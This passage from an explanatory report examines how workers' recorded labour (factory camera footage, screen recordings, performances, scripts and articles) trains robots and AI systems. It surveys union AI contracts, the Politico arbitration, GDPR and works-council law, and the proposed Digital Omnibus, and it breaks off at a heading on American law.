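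In October, NPR found similar conditions at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there for $90 a month, was wearing a camera for the third time. She learned from NPR's reporter that the footage would train robots. A *Guardian* investigation summarised by the labour network GoodElectronics found that factories were paid to take part and that many workers did not fully know how companies would use or sell the recordings.

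### What the footage has taught robots

On 9 November 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA introduced GR00T 2, a general model for controlling robots (Docca, 2026, *Practice Makes Precise*). The model predicts both the robot's next movement and what the camera will show next. When a robot pushes a part into a slot, for example, the model predicts how the arm moves and what happens when the part touches the edge. Video of people can help train the model to predict what the camera will show, even without robot commands.

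NVIDIA used about 403,000 hours of first-person human video, 23,500 hours of remote operation and 10,000 hours with handheld grippers, Huxiu reports. In a controlled comparison on 72 tasks with real robots, average progress through a task rose from 50% without the human video to 70% with all of it. On 50 tasks the robot had never done, it succeeded 40% of the time with no examples and 95% after five demonstrations of each task, which took less than three minutes to record. If this holds for factory work, an employer would need very little footage of its own staff, because the robot would learn the general skill from video of people elsewhere.

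EgoScale's results show how much the amount of video matters. Average task completion rose from 30% with 1,000 hours of human video to 71% with 20,000. The model's prediction error on held-back examples fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the hours:

E(H) ≈ a − b log H

Here E is the error, H is the number of hours, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of H reduces the error by the same amount, so going from 10,000 to 20,000 hours helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One extra hour reduces the error by about b/H, so an hour added at 20,000 hours helps about a twentieth as much as one added at 1,000. This helps explain why developers want millions of hours and why any one worker's recordings are worth little to them. Variety matters too. The robotics researcher 李钟毓 told 易 that repeating the same video 100,000 times would add hardly any useful information.

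*Ego Guidance* reports more modest results. Its model, which learned partly from first-person video, completed 40% of its trials on five two-armed tasks, while a rival trained on much more robot data completed 44%. Most of the model's failures came during grasping, which the paper attributes to having less robot data. Since video shows little about grip, more footage of people might not reduce these failures.

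It is hard to tell how much the factory workers contributed to any of these robots. *Zeva-Ego* trained its model on 4,439 hours of Egocentric-10K, but mixed in footage of daily life and other activities. General-purpose AI models are also learning to control robots. Huxiu reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of two-armed tasks, and that GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on another test but took more than 18 seconds per decision. Developers may need less factory footage if such models become faster.

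### No known replacements so far

There is no documented case of a robot trained on this footage replacing the people in it. Cost is a large part of the reason. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share would take 40 years to reach 10%.

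*로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐* (최, 2026) reports that packing is one of the few occupations in which robots can already compete on cost in the United States. Kirubakaran packs aprons, but for Indian wages. One household robot costs $20,000 before electricity and repairs, enough to pay her for more than 18 years. Ravi Shankar, the chief executive of Objectways, also expects robots to cost more than people in India. He told NPR that his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees, and for physically gruelling ones, such as removing the stems from chillies.

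Low wages protect Indian workers only from robots in their own factories. If a robot in a richer country could sew shirts cheaply, clothing brands might order fewer from India, and Indian tailors could lose work.

### Hired for the camera or recorded on the job

Other people record themselves for pay, and some factories pay staff extra to wear a camera.

| Who | Work on camera | Pay for the footage | What they knew |
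|---|---|---|---|
| Workers at the two Pearl companies | Their factory jobs | A carton of mango drink | Conflicting explanations |
| Garment worker in China | Her factory job | 10 yuan (about $1.40) an hour on top of wages | Not where the video would go |
| Market vendors in Bengaluru | Their own trade | Paid, on terms that changed within days | That robots might one day do their work |
| Housewife in Chennai | Her own housework | 250 rupees (just over $2) an hour | That it would train household robots |

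The Chennai housewife, Nagireddy Sriramyachandra, straps a phone to her head and films herself slicing mangoes, according to *The Indian workers training AI robots to take their jobs* (2026). She earns nearly three times as much per hour as the Pearl Global tailor. Even after his raise, he makes about 89 rupees an hour if he works 26 eight-hour days a month, and that covers both the sewing and the footage.

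Someone hired to film herself can turn the work down without losing another job. A factory worker who refuses a camera risks her whole wage, and her employer may use the footage to judge her. But she is paid even if the footage turns out to be useless, while people hired to film themselves often bear that risk. 易 tried a Chinese platform that pays a basic rate of 20 yuan for each approved hour. She earned less than 10 yuan for half an hour of wiping tables and similar chores, which produced just over 20 minutes of approved video. Renting the camera costs 19 to 39 yuan a day, so at the basic rate the first hour or two of approved video only covers the rent. McCullough, Newman and Nguyen (2026) write in *Robotics Is Coming for Workers’ Data. It’s Time for a National Response* that pay also tends to fall as more people join.

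The Bengaluru vendors had the clearest warning. In *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them* (2026), several told Newslaundry that the recruiters had explained what the robots might eventually do. But Kava reports in *In a Bengaluru market, vendors hired to train AI systems* that the vendors had no written contracts, so they had little to rely on when the payment terms changed.

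Someone who agrees to be recorded may also help automate other people's work. Sriramyachandra, who does her own housework, said she might get a robot one day, but paid cleaners could lose customers to such robots. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, told Scroll that footage of hands falls outside the usual idea of personal data, because no one can trace whose movements trained a model or whom it harms. She wants workers to hold collective rights over such footage. Most of the consent rules in India's data protection law do not take effect until mid-2027.

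## Union contracts on AI for performers, writers and journalists

Cameras record film actors at work, as they did the tailors near Delhi, but the actors have a contract that limits how producers can use the recordings. They won it through collective bargaining, in which a union negotiates working terms with employers. SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and other performers, agreed AI terms with film and television studios in 2023, after a strike of several months, and with video game companies in 2025, after a strike of nearly a year. The Writers Guild of America, which represents screenwriters, and the NewsGuild, which represents journalists, have also negotiated AI terms. The performers' contracts protect actors well against AI copies of themselves, but much less against AI systems that learn from thousands of actors at once.

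### Consent for each use

A digital replica is a computer-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Theatrical Television MOA* (2023), its memorandum of agreement with the studios, sets the rules for film and television. A producer that wants an actor's help in making a replica, usually by scanning her, must tell her 48 hours ahead, or when it hires her if that is later. It also needs her consent, either in a separate document or in a passage of her contract that she signs or initials separately. To use the replica in scenes she did not record, the producer needs her consent to that use as well, and this consent must include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended use.

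To use a performer's replica in another film, the producer must get a new signature from her and negotiate a new fee. It can't collect that signature when it first hires her, unless the films belong to a group it names in advance, such as a trilogy. Even then, the early consent counts only if she also works on the later films or has died before they begin production.

A producer doesn't need an actor's consent to fix continuity, remove noise or adjust a costume, or to alter a scene that stays "substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the 2023 terms, a producer could also change an actor's voice and lip movements without consent to dub her into another language.

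Critics argue that consent means little if an actor has to give it to get the job. The union contract allows this for the film she is being hired for. The producer can put the requests to scan her and to use her replica in that film into the hiring contract, and the AI clauses don't stop it from choosing someone else if she declines. A star can probably refuse and keep the part, but a background actor may find the consent clause on the voucher for a single day's work. The ban on collecting consent at hiring solves this problem only for later films.

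The 2026 contract requires a producer to have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, but the producer does not have to volunteer that reason, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). An actor who is afraid to refuse a scan may also be afraid to ask the reason for it.

### Pay for the days an actor does not work

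When a producer uses an actor's replica in scenes she would otherwise have performed, the producer pays her for the days those scenes would have taken. Suppose she earns $1,500 a day and works for one day, and her replica appears in scenes that would have taken four more. The producer owes her $7,500 for the five days. She also gets the residuals (payments for later showings) that she would have earned by acting the scenes herself. The producer must estimate the number of days in good faith and by objective criteria.

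This rule removes much of the financial reason to replace an actor with a replica. The producer can still save on the set, the crew and the actor's travel, but not on her wage.

The contract does not require extra pay in every case. Some highly paid actors on flat-fee contracts get none, and neither does an actor whose salary would already have covered the additional days. A producer also owes nothing for altering a scene that the actor performed in person. The contract gives the example of moving an actor from the front seat of a car to the back.

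The contract also bars producers from using background actors' replicas to avoid hiring the background actors it requires for a scene. If a background actor's replica plays a principal role, the actor gets a principal performer's minimum rate for the days the role would have taken.

An arbitrator who finds a violation can award only money. If a producer uses an actor's replica in a scene she never agreed to, the arbitrator can award her damages but can't order the producer to cut the scene.

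### Synthetic performers and training under the 2023 terms

A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that looks like a real actor but not like anyone in particular. The producer must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain over "appropriate consideration, if any", which leaves open whether anyone gets paid. The producer needs an actor's consent only if it puts her name and a facial feature, such as her eyes, into the prompt and the result is recognisable as hers.

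The terms on training were weaker still. The studios agreed to meet the union regularly to discuss payment, again "if any", for recordings used to train AI systems that create synthetic performers. They did not agree to pay actors or to get their consent before using the recordings.

### Video game voices and payment by the line

The 2025 video game agreement bases pay for vocal replicas on lines rather than days, since software can generate a voice in seconds. A performer receives one session fee for every 300 lines her replica generates, at about ten words a line, according to Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement* (2025). She would receive five session fees for 1,500 lines.

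Some games generate dialogue during play, so nobody knows in advance how much a character will say. The minimum pay for this dialogue is 7.5 times the basic union rate, according to GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*.

As in film, a company generally can't ask for consent to later games when it first hires a performer, though it can for a planned series. It must disclose whether the replica will generate dialogue live and whether the material contains violence, sexual content or slurs. Within 90 days of a game's release, it must also report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Meta's employees had no comparable way to check what the company did with their recordings.

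The protections depend on whether listeners can recognise the performer. Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) explains that a replica must be "objectively identifiable" as a specific person, a phrase the agreement does not clearly define. If a company used an actor's recordings to generate a monster's voice that nobody could identify as hers, it might owe her nothing for the replica.

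The union and the companies also disagreed about old recordings. In March 2025, SAG-AFTRA (2025) objected that the companies' offer covered only work done after the agreement took effect. Under that offer, a company could have built voices from its archive without consent or payment, which the union said would make the AI protections "useless".

### Writers and AI drafts

The Writers Guild's 2023 contract established that AI cannot be a writer. If a studio gives a screenwriter an AI-generated draft, the draft does not count as source material, so it can't reduce her credit or her pay. Without this rule, a studio could generate a poor script and hire her to fix it at the lower rate for a rewrite.

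The contract also bars studios from forcing writers to use AI and requires studios to disclose any AI-generated material they give writers. A writer may use AI if the studio agrees. A studio can still ask a writer to rewrite an AI draft, but it has to pay her as though she had written the script from scratch. Her changes would resemble the staff corrections that Airbnb used to retrain its support assistant.

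The Guild and the studios did not settle whether studios could train AI on scripts. The Guild kept the ability to challenge such training (DLA Piper, 2023), but the contract neither banned it nor set a price for it.

### What the 2026 negotiations changed

Both unions reached four-year agreements with the studios in 2026. SAG-AFTRA's members approved theirs in June with 91% of the vote, on a turnout of about 19%. Their agreement closed several gaps in the 2023 terms.

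| Use of AI | 2023 terms | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from a film's own footage, without a scan | No explicit rule | Same protections as a replica made with a scan |
| Altering a recorded scene | No consent if the change fits the script | Only a script the actor had by her last day on the scene counts |
| Replica made outside the actor's employment on the film | Consent, with the fee open to negotiation | At least the daily minimum, plus any residuals due |
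| Dubbing into another language | No consent | Consent, for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Selling a replica to another company | No explicit rule | The producer stays responsible unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the terms |
| Synthetic performer in a human role | Notice to the union and bargaining | Must bring "significant additional value"; possible damages above a human actor's pay |
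| Licensing recordings for AI training | Meetings about training in general | Written notice of some licences, and discussion on request |

TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that the phrase "significant additional value" has no agreed definition. The comparison it requires may matter more, because a producer has to show that the synthetic performer adds value beyond what either a human performance or a replica of a real actor could provide. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, said of synthetic performers and replicas that there was "very little distinction between the two in terms of capabilities". If he is right, few synthetic performers could pass the test, because a producer could almost always get the same result by using a replica and paying the actor.

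The change in damages also matters because damages can deter a producer only if they may exceed the wage it saved. If a human actor would have cost $20,000 and an arbitrator could never award more than that, a producer that broke the rule would pay no more than if it had hired the actor, and would pay nothing if the union did not notice.

On training, the unions got information but no right to payment. Under the text published by the Writers Guild of America (2026), a studio must notify the Guild if it licenses scripts to train an AI system, but only when all of these conditions hold:

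- The licence goes to a company that is not affiliated with the studio.
- That company pays the studio.
- The system is commercially available to the public.
- The purpose is to create new outputs.

The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any". SAG-AFTRA's new clause on recorded performances is almost identical.

A studio would not have to give this notice if it trained a script-writing system on its own archive for internal use, although that is the closest parallel to an employer using its staff's records to build a substitute for them. The Guild could ask about the system at its twice-yearly meetings with the studio, and the clause preserves the Guild's rights under federal labour law to seek information. However, the agreement gives the Guild no claim to a share of the savings.

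The Guild also had to balance AI against other demands. Its health fund was in financial trouble, so the union made the fund a main focus of the talks and won a projected $280 million in new company contributions, according to the Writers Guild of America's *Summary of the 2026 WGA MBA* (2026). Jackson Lewis' *AI Stays at Center Stage at Entertainment Industry Collective Bargaining Talks* (2026) reports that film directors negotiated similar notice of training licences and an employer-funded programme to help them adapt to AI.

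SAG-AFTRA has since raised the issue with other employers. In October, it put a television animation deal with expanded AI protections to a vote, according to *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026). In November, it reached a tentative agreement with Netflix, which has its own contract with the union.

### Politico's two AI tools

Journalists at the American news company Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified their first union contract in 2024. The contract requires management to give 60 days' notice and bargain in good faith before introducing AI tools that materially affect the journalists' job duties. It also requires human oversight and compliance with journalistic ethics.

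In August 2024 the union filed grievances over two tools, according to the NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* (2026). Live Summaries published AI-written coverage of major political events, including that month's Democratic National Convention. Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers. These reports cited articles by Politico's journalists, so the tool used the staff's past work to do something close to their current work.

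The arbitrator ruled for the union in November 2025. According to the union's account, carried by Press Gazette, he found that:

- Politico had given neither the required notice nor a chance to bargain over either tool;
- Live Summaries appeared prominently on the homepage without human editing, and Politico left factual errors uncorrected;
- the Report-Builder's work also went out without editorial review, with errors and misinterpretations that would not have met newsroom standards.

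After the ruling, the two sides negotiated over a remedy for months, and in 2026 Politico agreed to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries. This was a stronger result than an actor could get under the 2023 film contract, which lets an arbitrator award only money.

The contract does not give journalists a veto, however. Politico could have given 60 days' notice, bargained, assigned editors to check the output and then launched both tools. The arbitrator wrote that AI "as used in these instances, cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". More accurate tools would weaken that part of his reasoning, but a company would still have to give notice and provide human oversight.

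The case also dealt little with the use of the journalists' archive. The reported findings concern how Politico introduced and supervised the tools, not whether it needed permission to use the articles. The union's announcement mentions no payment to the reporters whose work the Report-Builder cited.

### The producers' case for flexibility

Producers altered performances digitally long before generative AI, and the 2023 film contract acknowledges this. Its exceptions for routine editing let producers make some changes without an actor's signature. If every correction required one, a single actor who could not be reached might delay a whole release. Being able to move an actor digitally to the back seat of a car, for example, can help a producer avoid bringing the cast and crew back for a day.

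Cost is the more contentious argument. Davis+Gilbert expects more game producers to consider AI because they can freely negotiate the price of replicas made from work outside the game agreement, such as a podcast interview, or by entering a performer's name into an AI tool. These replicas may cost less than a live performance. A cheaper replica could let the producer of a small game use an actor it would otherwise never employ, but it could also replace a recording session that a company would have paid for. A fixed minimum price protects the actor in the second case but could deter the small producer from using her replica.

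The studios proposed the four-year term, a year longer than usual, to make the industry more stable, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The union agreed only after the studios improved their offer. The longer term gives producers time to plan, but it leaves performers with the 2026 rules until mid-2030, however much AI improves before then.

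The contracts bind only the companies that sign them. A producer outside the agreements can use synthetic performers without passing SAG-AFTRA's test, and its cost advantage may grow as the terms become stricter.

### Why these workers won terms

Performers, writers and journalists do work that others can trace to them. Audiences recognize an actor's face and voice, screenwriters are named in credits, and reporters have bylines. Once a model has been trained on a support worker's best reply along with thousands of others, that reply is hard to trace to the worker.

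The film contract is unusually good evidence that performers win stronger protections when an AI use can be traced to one person. In the same negotiations with the studios after the strike, the union won consent and pay for replicas, but only bargaining over synthetic performers and meetings about training, so bargaining power alone can't explain the difference. A replica copies one person, who can object and ask for payment, while a synthetic face may draw on thousands of performances, and nobody can say how much any one actor contributed. The studios may also have resisted harder on synthetic performers because these could save them the actor's entire wage.

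Strikes made it expensive for companies to refuse the unions' demands. A film can't continue for long without its cast, and studios can't easily replace well-known actors. During the video game strike, SAG-AFTRA also offered an interim agreement that let companies keep working with union performers if they accepted certain AI terms, while their competitors could not.

Politico's journalists had a smaller union, with about 225 members, and relied on a clause that an arbitrator could enforce. Spirit's flight attendants also had a union, but the airline was no longer flying, so a strike could not have disrupted flights. Their settlement with Google covered only privacy. Klarna's support agents were outsourced, so they were not its employees.

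Digital replicas could weaken strikes, since a studio that had scanned its cast might keep filming without them. The 2026 film contract therefore bars studios from using a replica during a strike if the actor's consent is required and she could have refused to work. The video game agreement similarly suspends consent during a strike, but a game that already generates dialogue live can continue to do so. Neither rule covers synthetic performers, because there is no actor to withdraw consent.

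## European data protection law and works councils

Workers in the European Union (EU) have some rights over records of their work even if they don't belong to a union. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including records of an employee's messages, clicks and screen activity. Some workplaces also have a works council, an elected body of employees with legal rights to be informed, consulted or asked for agreement.

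Meta kept its recording of workers' keystrokes and screens out of Europe, but no European court or regulator is known to have ruled on such a programme. To see how strong the legal obstacles are, suppose an insurer wants to record the screens of its claims handlers in Hamburg and Lyon for three months and use the recordings to train an AI agent to settle claims.

### Why an employee's consent rarely counts

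The insurer needs a legal basis for the recording, and the GDPR offers six. One is consent, which is valid only if people can refuse without suffering for it. The European Data Protection Board, where national regulators agree on how to apply the GDPR, called consent from employees "problematic" in its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*, because workers rarely feel free to refuse their employer. The Board accepts exceptions. For example, if a film crew is shooting in an office, the employer can ask staff for consent, provided that anyone who declines gets an equivalent desk elsewhere in the building.

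The insurer could also let people decline to be recorded. But a claims handler may fear that refusing will count against her when the agent is ready and the insurer decides whom to keep. If she agrees, she can withdraw her consent at any time, and the insurer must then stop recording her. Under German law, an employee's consent may count as freely given if she gains an advantage or wants the same thing as her employer. A bonus might count as an advantage, but it is harder to argue that she and the insurer want the same thing when the agent may take over her tasks.

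### What "legitimate interest" requires

The more realistic basis is legitimate interest, which does not need anyone's consent. The Board explained how it applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024*, adopted in December 2024 at the request of Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A company must show that:

1. its interest is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative;
2. it needs the personal data to pursue that interest, and no less intrusive method would work;
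3. the interests and rights of the people in the data do not outweigh its own.

Building an agent that settles claims is probably a legitimate interest, but it is harder to prove that processing the workers' data is necessary. Paul and Sterling reported in May 2026 that Meta's spokesperson Dave Arnold had told Reuters the company's programme focused on how people use computers, not on the content of their screens. If the insurer said the same, a regulator could ask why it stored the content. If it said the agent needed the content to learn how handlers judge a claim, it would have to explain why volunteers could not demonstrate this on invented claims. Either case would be hard to make because there is so little published evidence on how much real workplace data adds.

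The final step is to weigh the insurer's interest against the effect on staff. The Board wrote that regulators should consider whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used for training, and that telling them about it is not enough on its own to create that expectation. A company can improve its position by replacing names with codes, leaving time between collection and training so that people can object, or letting anyone opt out without giving a reason. The Board mentioned possible effects on the right to work, giving the example of AI that screens job applicants. It did not discuss workers whose records are used to train AI that replaces them, so it is unclear how much weight a regulator would give to that effect.

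Earlier decisions on monitoring suggest that regulators would be strict. In December 2024 the French regulator, CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for monitoring staff excessively, partly with software that measured inactivity and took regular screenshots. CNIL objected that the screenshots could capture private emails and passwords. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in 2017 that an employer could not use evidence from a keystroke logger against a worker it had no concrete reason to suspect. The insurer's recordings would capture the same private material, even if its aim was to train a model and not to judge anyone.

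Claims handlers also look at medical records. Legitimate interest is not enough to process data about health, religion or union membership, which requires a separate exception. The insurer would have to blank out those parts of the screen before storing anything. Its customers also have rights over their data, and they have no employment contract with the insurer.

### Reusing messages and old calls

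A company that collected personal data for one purpose can generally use it for another only if the two are compatible. The GDPR lists what to consider: the link between the purposes, the company's relationship with the people whose data it collected, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for those people, and safeguards such as encryption.

This rule matters most for archives. If the insurer had recorded ten years of calls to settle disputes with customers, using them to train a substitute for its staff would be a very different purpose, with possibly serious consequences for those staff. A new recording programme can more easily meet the rule, because the insurer can name AI training as the purpose from the start. But the recordings would also capture messages on screen that people wrote for other reasons. Kleanthi Sardeli, a legal expert at the Austrian privacy group noyb,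 told Reuters that employees' chats are for work communication and that feeding them to an AI model is "incompatible with that initial purpose". This is an advocate's reading, and a court could decide that training a model to help with the same work is close enough to the original purpose. The Board did not address compatible purposes in its 2024 opinion.

### Access, objection and the trained model

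A claims handler can ask for a copy of her data under the GDPR. The insurer must normally answer within a month, or three months in complex cases. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, report that content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria used this right to obtain employment contracts and confidentiality agreements they had never received. The GDPR applied because their employers' data passed through Europe. The handler could find out whether the insurer had kept her private messages, but she could not tell from a copy of the recordings whether the model had learned her way of assessing a claim.

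If the insurer relies on legitimate interest to process her data, she can also object for reasons to do with her own situation. The insurer must then stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that outweigh her interests.

Meta told staff that it would separate its recordings from information identifying the employee, so it could not look up or delete one person's data. The GDPR excuses a company from access and deletion requests if it cannot identify the person. However, an employee can supply details that help, such as the text of a message and when she sent it. The company has to show that it still can't find her data, which is difficult if the recorded messages contain names.

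Deleting the recordings may not be enough once the insurer has trained a model on them. The Board wrote that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting someone's data out of it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. If a company trained a model illegally, a regulator can order it to delete the data or even the model. But the Board concluded that the GDPR does not apply to the later use of an anonymous model, even if the training was illegal, so the insurer might be fined for the recording and still keep the agent.

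### European messages in Meta's American recordings

Meta's software ran only on computers in the United States, but Meta confirmed to staff that the software captured emails and chats with colleagues abroad. If an engineer in Dublin told a colleague in California that she needed time off for an operation, her message could enter the training data even though the software wasn't running on her laptop.

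Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its main privacy regulator in the EU, that neither European employees' data nor recordings of screen content fell within the tool's "primary purpose". The GDPR has no general exemption for data that a company collects unintentionally, so Meta's statement does not settle whether the capture was legal. Sardeli said even limited or indirect capture could break the rules, and that one question was whether it counted as incidental or as monitoring.

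By 1 June the Commission had not opened a formal investigation, according to The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026). Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties called for one, saying the case concerned "every employee in every sector where they could be replaced." Meta suspended the programme three weeks later, after the internal leak.

The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but collecting them is slow. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay. An order to delete a model could therefore deter a company more than a fine.

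### In Germany, agreement before recording

If the insurer's Hamburg staff had elected a works council, the insurer would need the council's agreement before it started recording, even with a sound legal basis. Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act requires this agreement before an employer introduces technology meant to monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and the Federal Labour Court has long interpreted this to include any technology *able* to monitor them. The insurer would still need agreement if it promised, as Meta did, not to use the recordings to assess anyone, because a manager could still see from them how many claims each handler had settled.

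If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The board might let the insurer record the claims program but not email, require the recordings to be deleted after 30 days and ban any use in appraisals. If the insurer starts without an agreement, the works council can ask a labour court to stop it. The council can also bring in an expert at the employer's cost when it has to assess AI.

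The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2024 that an agreement between an employer and a works council cannot lower the GDPR's standards. In that case, a German company had sent its parent more staff data than its works council agreement allowed, including salaries and home addresses, to test new personnel software. The worker who sued asked for €3,000, and the Federal Labour Court awarded him €200 in 2025. Damages of that size would deter few employers, though a thousand such awards would total €200,000.

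In January 2024 the Hamburg Labour Court refused a request from a corporate group's works council to block ChatGPT until the council had agreed to its use. The company had allowed staff to use ChatGPT for work and published guidelines, including a duty to label what AI had produced. The court found that the employer could not use ChatGPT to monitor staff, because they opened it in a web browser with their own private accounts. OpenAI might record when they used it and what they typed, but the employer had no access to that information. The court also found that the guidelines concerned how people did their work, which the employer may decide alone.

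The reasoning does little to help the insurer, because the insurer would hold the recordings itself. Under the same reasoning, the chance that ChatGPT will replace staff would not be enough to give a works council a say over a company's use of it.

### In France, consultation before use

In French companies with at least 50 employees, management must consult the works council, called the social and economic committee, before it introduces new technology or ways of monitoring staff. The committee has one month to give its opinion, or two if it hires an expert. If it gives no opinion in that time, the law counts this as a negative opinion. The employer must wait for the consultation to finish, but it can then go ahead even if the opinion is negative.

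The Nanterre court, near Paris, enforced that wait in February 2025. Management had presented a plan for several AI tools to the committee in January 2024 and began a pilot before the consultation ended. The company argued that it was only testing the tools. The judge found that the employees concerned were already using them, at least in part, and that the pilot was therefore a first stage of introducing them. She ordered the company to suspend the tools until the consultation ended, with a penalty of €1,000 a day for violations, and to pay the committee €5,000 in provisional damages.

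The case concerned the use of AI tools, not recordings of staff, but the insurer would face the same problem in Lyon. It could not record 50 volunteers as a trial and only then consult the committee about the other handlers.

### No veto over automation and no share in the gains

The GDPR regulates personal data and does not cover skills as such. If the insurer legally records how a handler spots a doubtful claim and then removes everything that identifies her, the GDPR gives her no rights over the agent it trains on the remaining data. Tighanimine and colleagues note that scholars have long doubted whether general data protection laws suit employment.

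Works councils have more influence, but only over certain decisions. The Hamburg council could delay the recording because recordings can reveal how people work. It could not stop the insurer from automating claims with an agent bought from another company, although it could negotiate over any monitoring the agent made possible. In practice, a council can threaten delay to bargain for retraining or a promise not to dismiss anyone. If the insurer later makes large job cuts, German law lets the council demand a social plan, which usually includes severance pay. The payments compensate people for losing their jobs and do not depend on how much money the agent makes.

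Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, argues from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights that workers should have a say in decisions that change their working conditions. Works councils give them some say. Marciniak distinguishes this from a right to a share of every technological gain, which neither works councils nor the GDPR provides.

Protection also depends on where a person works. Most German workplaces have no works council, because staff have to elect one and often don't. Freelancers and agency staff may have little say in the councils of the companies that use their work.

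### Employers' objections: delay and cost

An insurer in the United States could start recording within days, while a European competitor waits two months in France and possibly longer in Germany, where the law sets no deadline for the conciliation board. When the committee hires an expert on new technology, a French company pays 80% of the fee, while a German company pays for both the expert and the board. The European insurer may have to negotiate again if a later version of the software records more. A delay of half a year can give a rival enough time to release a better agent.

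Uncertainty may be a bigger problem for the insurer than the wait. It could spend months on a legal assessment, collect the data and still learn from a regulator that it failed the balancing test. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, argues that doubts about legitimate interest have held back AI development in Europe.

Skipping consultation also has drawbacks. Meta had to suspend its programme after about as long as a French consultation with an expert takes. A works council might not have prevented the leak, but an obvious question for it to ask would have been who could open the recordings.

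### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law that should save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026). A new article would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI. In April 2026 the EU's member states opposed this article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of it.

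| Issue | GDPR now | Commission's proposal | Member states' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for AI training | Legitimate interest, if the company passes the tests | The law names AI training as a possible legitimate interest | Much the same |
| Right to object | Company can refuse on compelling grounds | Unconditional | The existing right, whatever the legal basis |
| Health and other sensitive data | Needs a specific exception | New exception for remnants in training data | Remnants only; company must delete them when found or keep them out of the output |
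| Coded data given to someone else | Depends on whether the recipient can identify people | Narrower definition of personal data | Not personal data for a recipient who can't identify people |
| Requests for access | Company can refuse if unfounded or excessive | Also if made for purposes other than data protection | Easier to refuse if unfounded or excessive |

The main dispute is how much of the balancing test would survive. noyb (2026), in *EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”*, reads the member states' text as an automatic permission that puts AI companies' profits above people's rights. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, writes that companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people affected, because the text relies on the existing rule on legitimate interest. If Cornelißen is right, the insurer would gain certainty about the first test but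 still have to pass the other two.

The member states would give workers a weaker right to object than the Commission proposed. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes the Commission's version as an unconditional right, so a claims handler could have objected to the use of her data without giving a reason. Under the member states' version, the insurer employing her could try to override her objection.

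The rule on coded data could matter most for sales of staff records. A buyer that received archives like Spirit's, with workers identified only by codes such as P-2081, could treat them as outside the GDPR if it had no means of finding out who the workers were. The Court of Justice had already moved toward this position in September 2025.

*Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the Commission's proposal weakens employees' data protection rights. Limits on access requests would make it harder for workers to discover misuse. The content moderators in Kenya and Nigeria wanted their contracts, and a company could have argued that this had nothing to do with data protection.

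Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), although noyb counts Germany among the position's supporters. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and negotiations on the final text can begin only after that. None of the proposals would change national law on works councils, so the insurer would still need its Hamburg council's agreement before recording any screens.

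## American law and the Washington worker data bill

An insurer could record claims handlers' screens much more easily in Columbus, Ohio, than in Hamburg or Lyon. In Ohio, it would not need a works council's agreement or the kind of legal basis the GDPR requires. American employers generally own what their staff write and the records on their computers, and they can usually monitor staff after telling them. A union can make an employer negotiate first, but few private-sector workers have one. A bill in Washington state would restrict the use and sale of staff records for AI training, whether or not the staff have a union.

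### Why the employer owns the records

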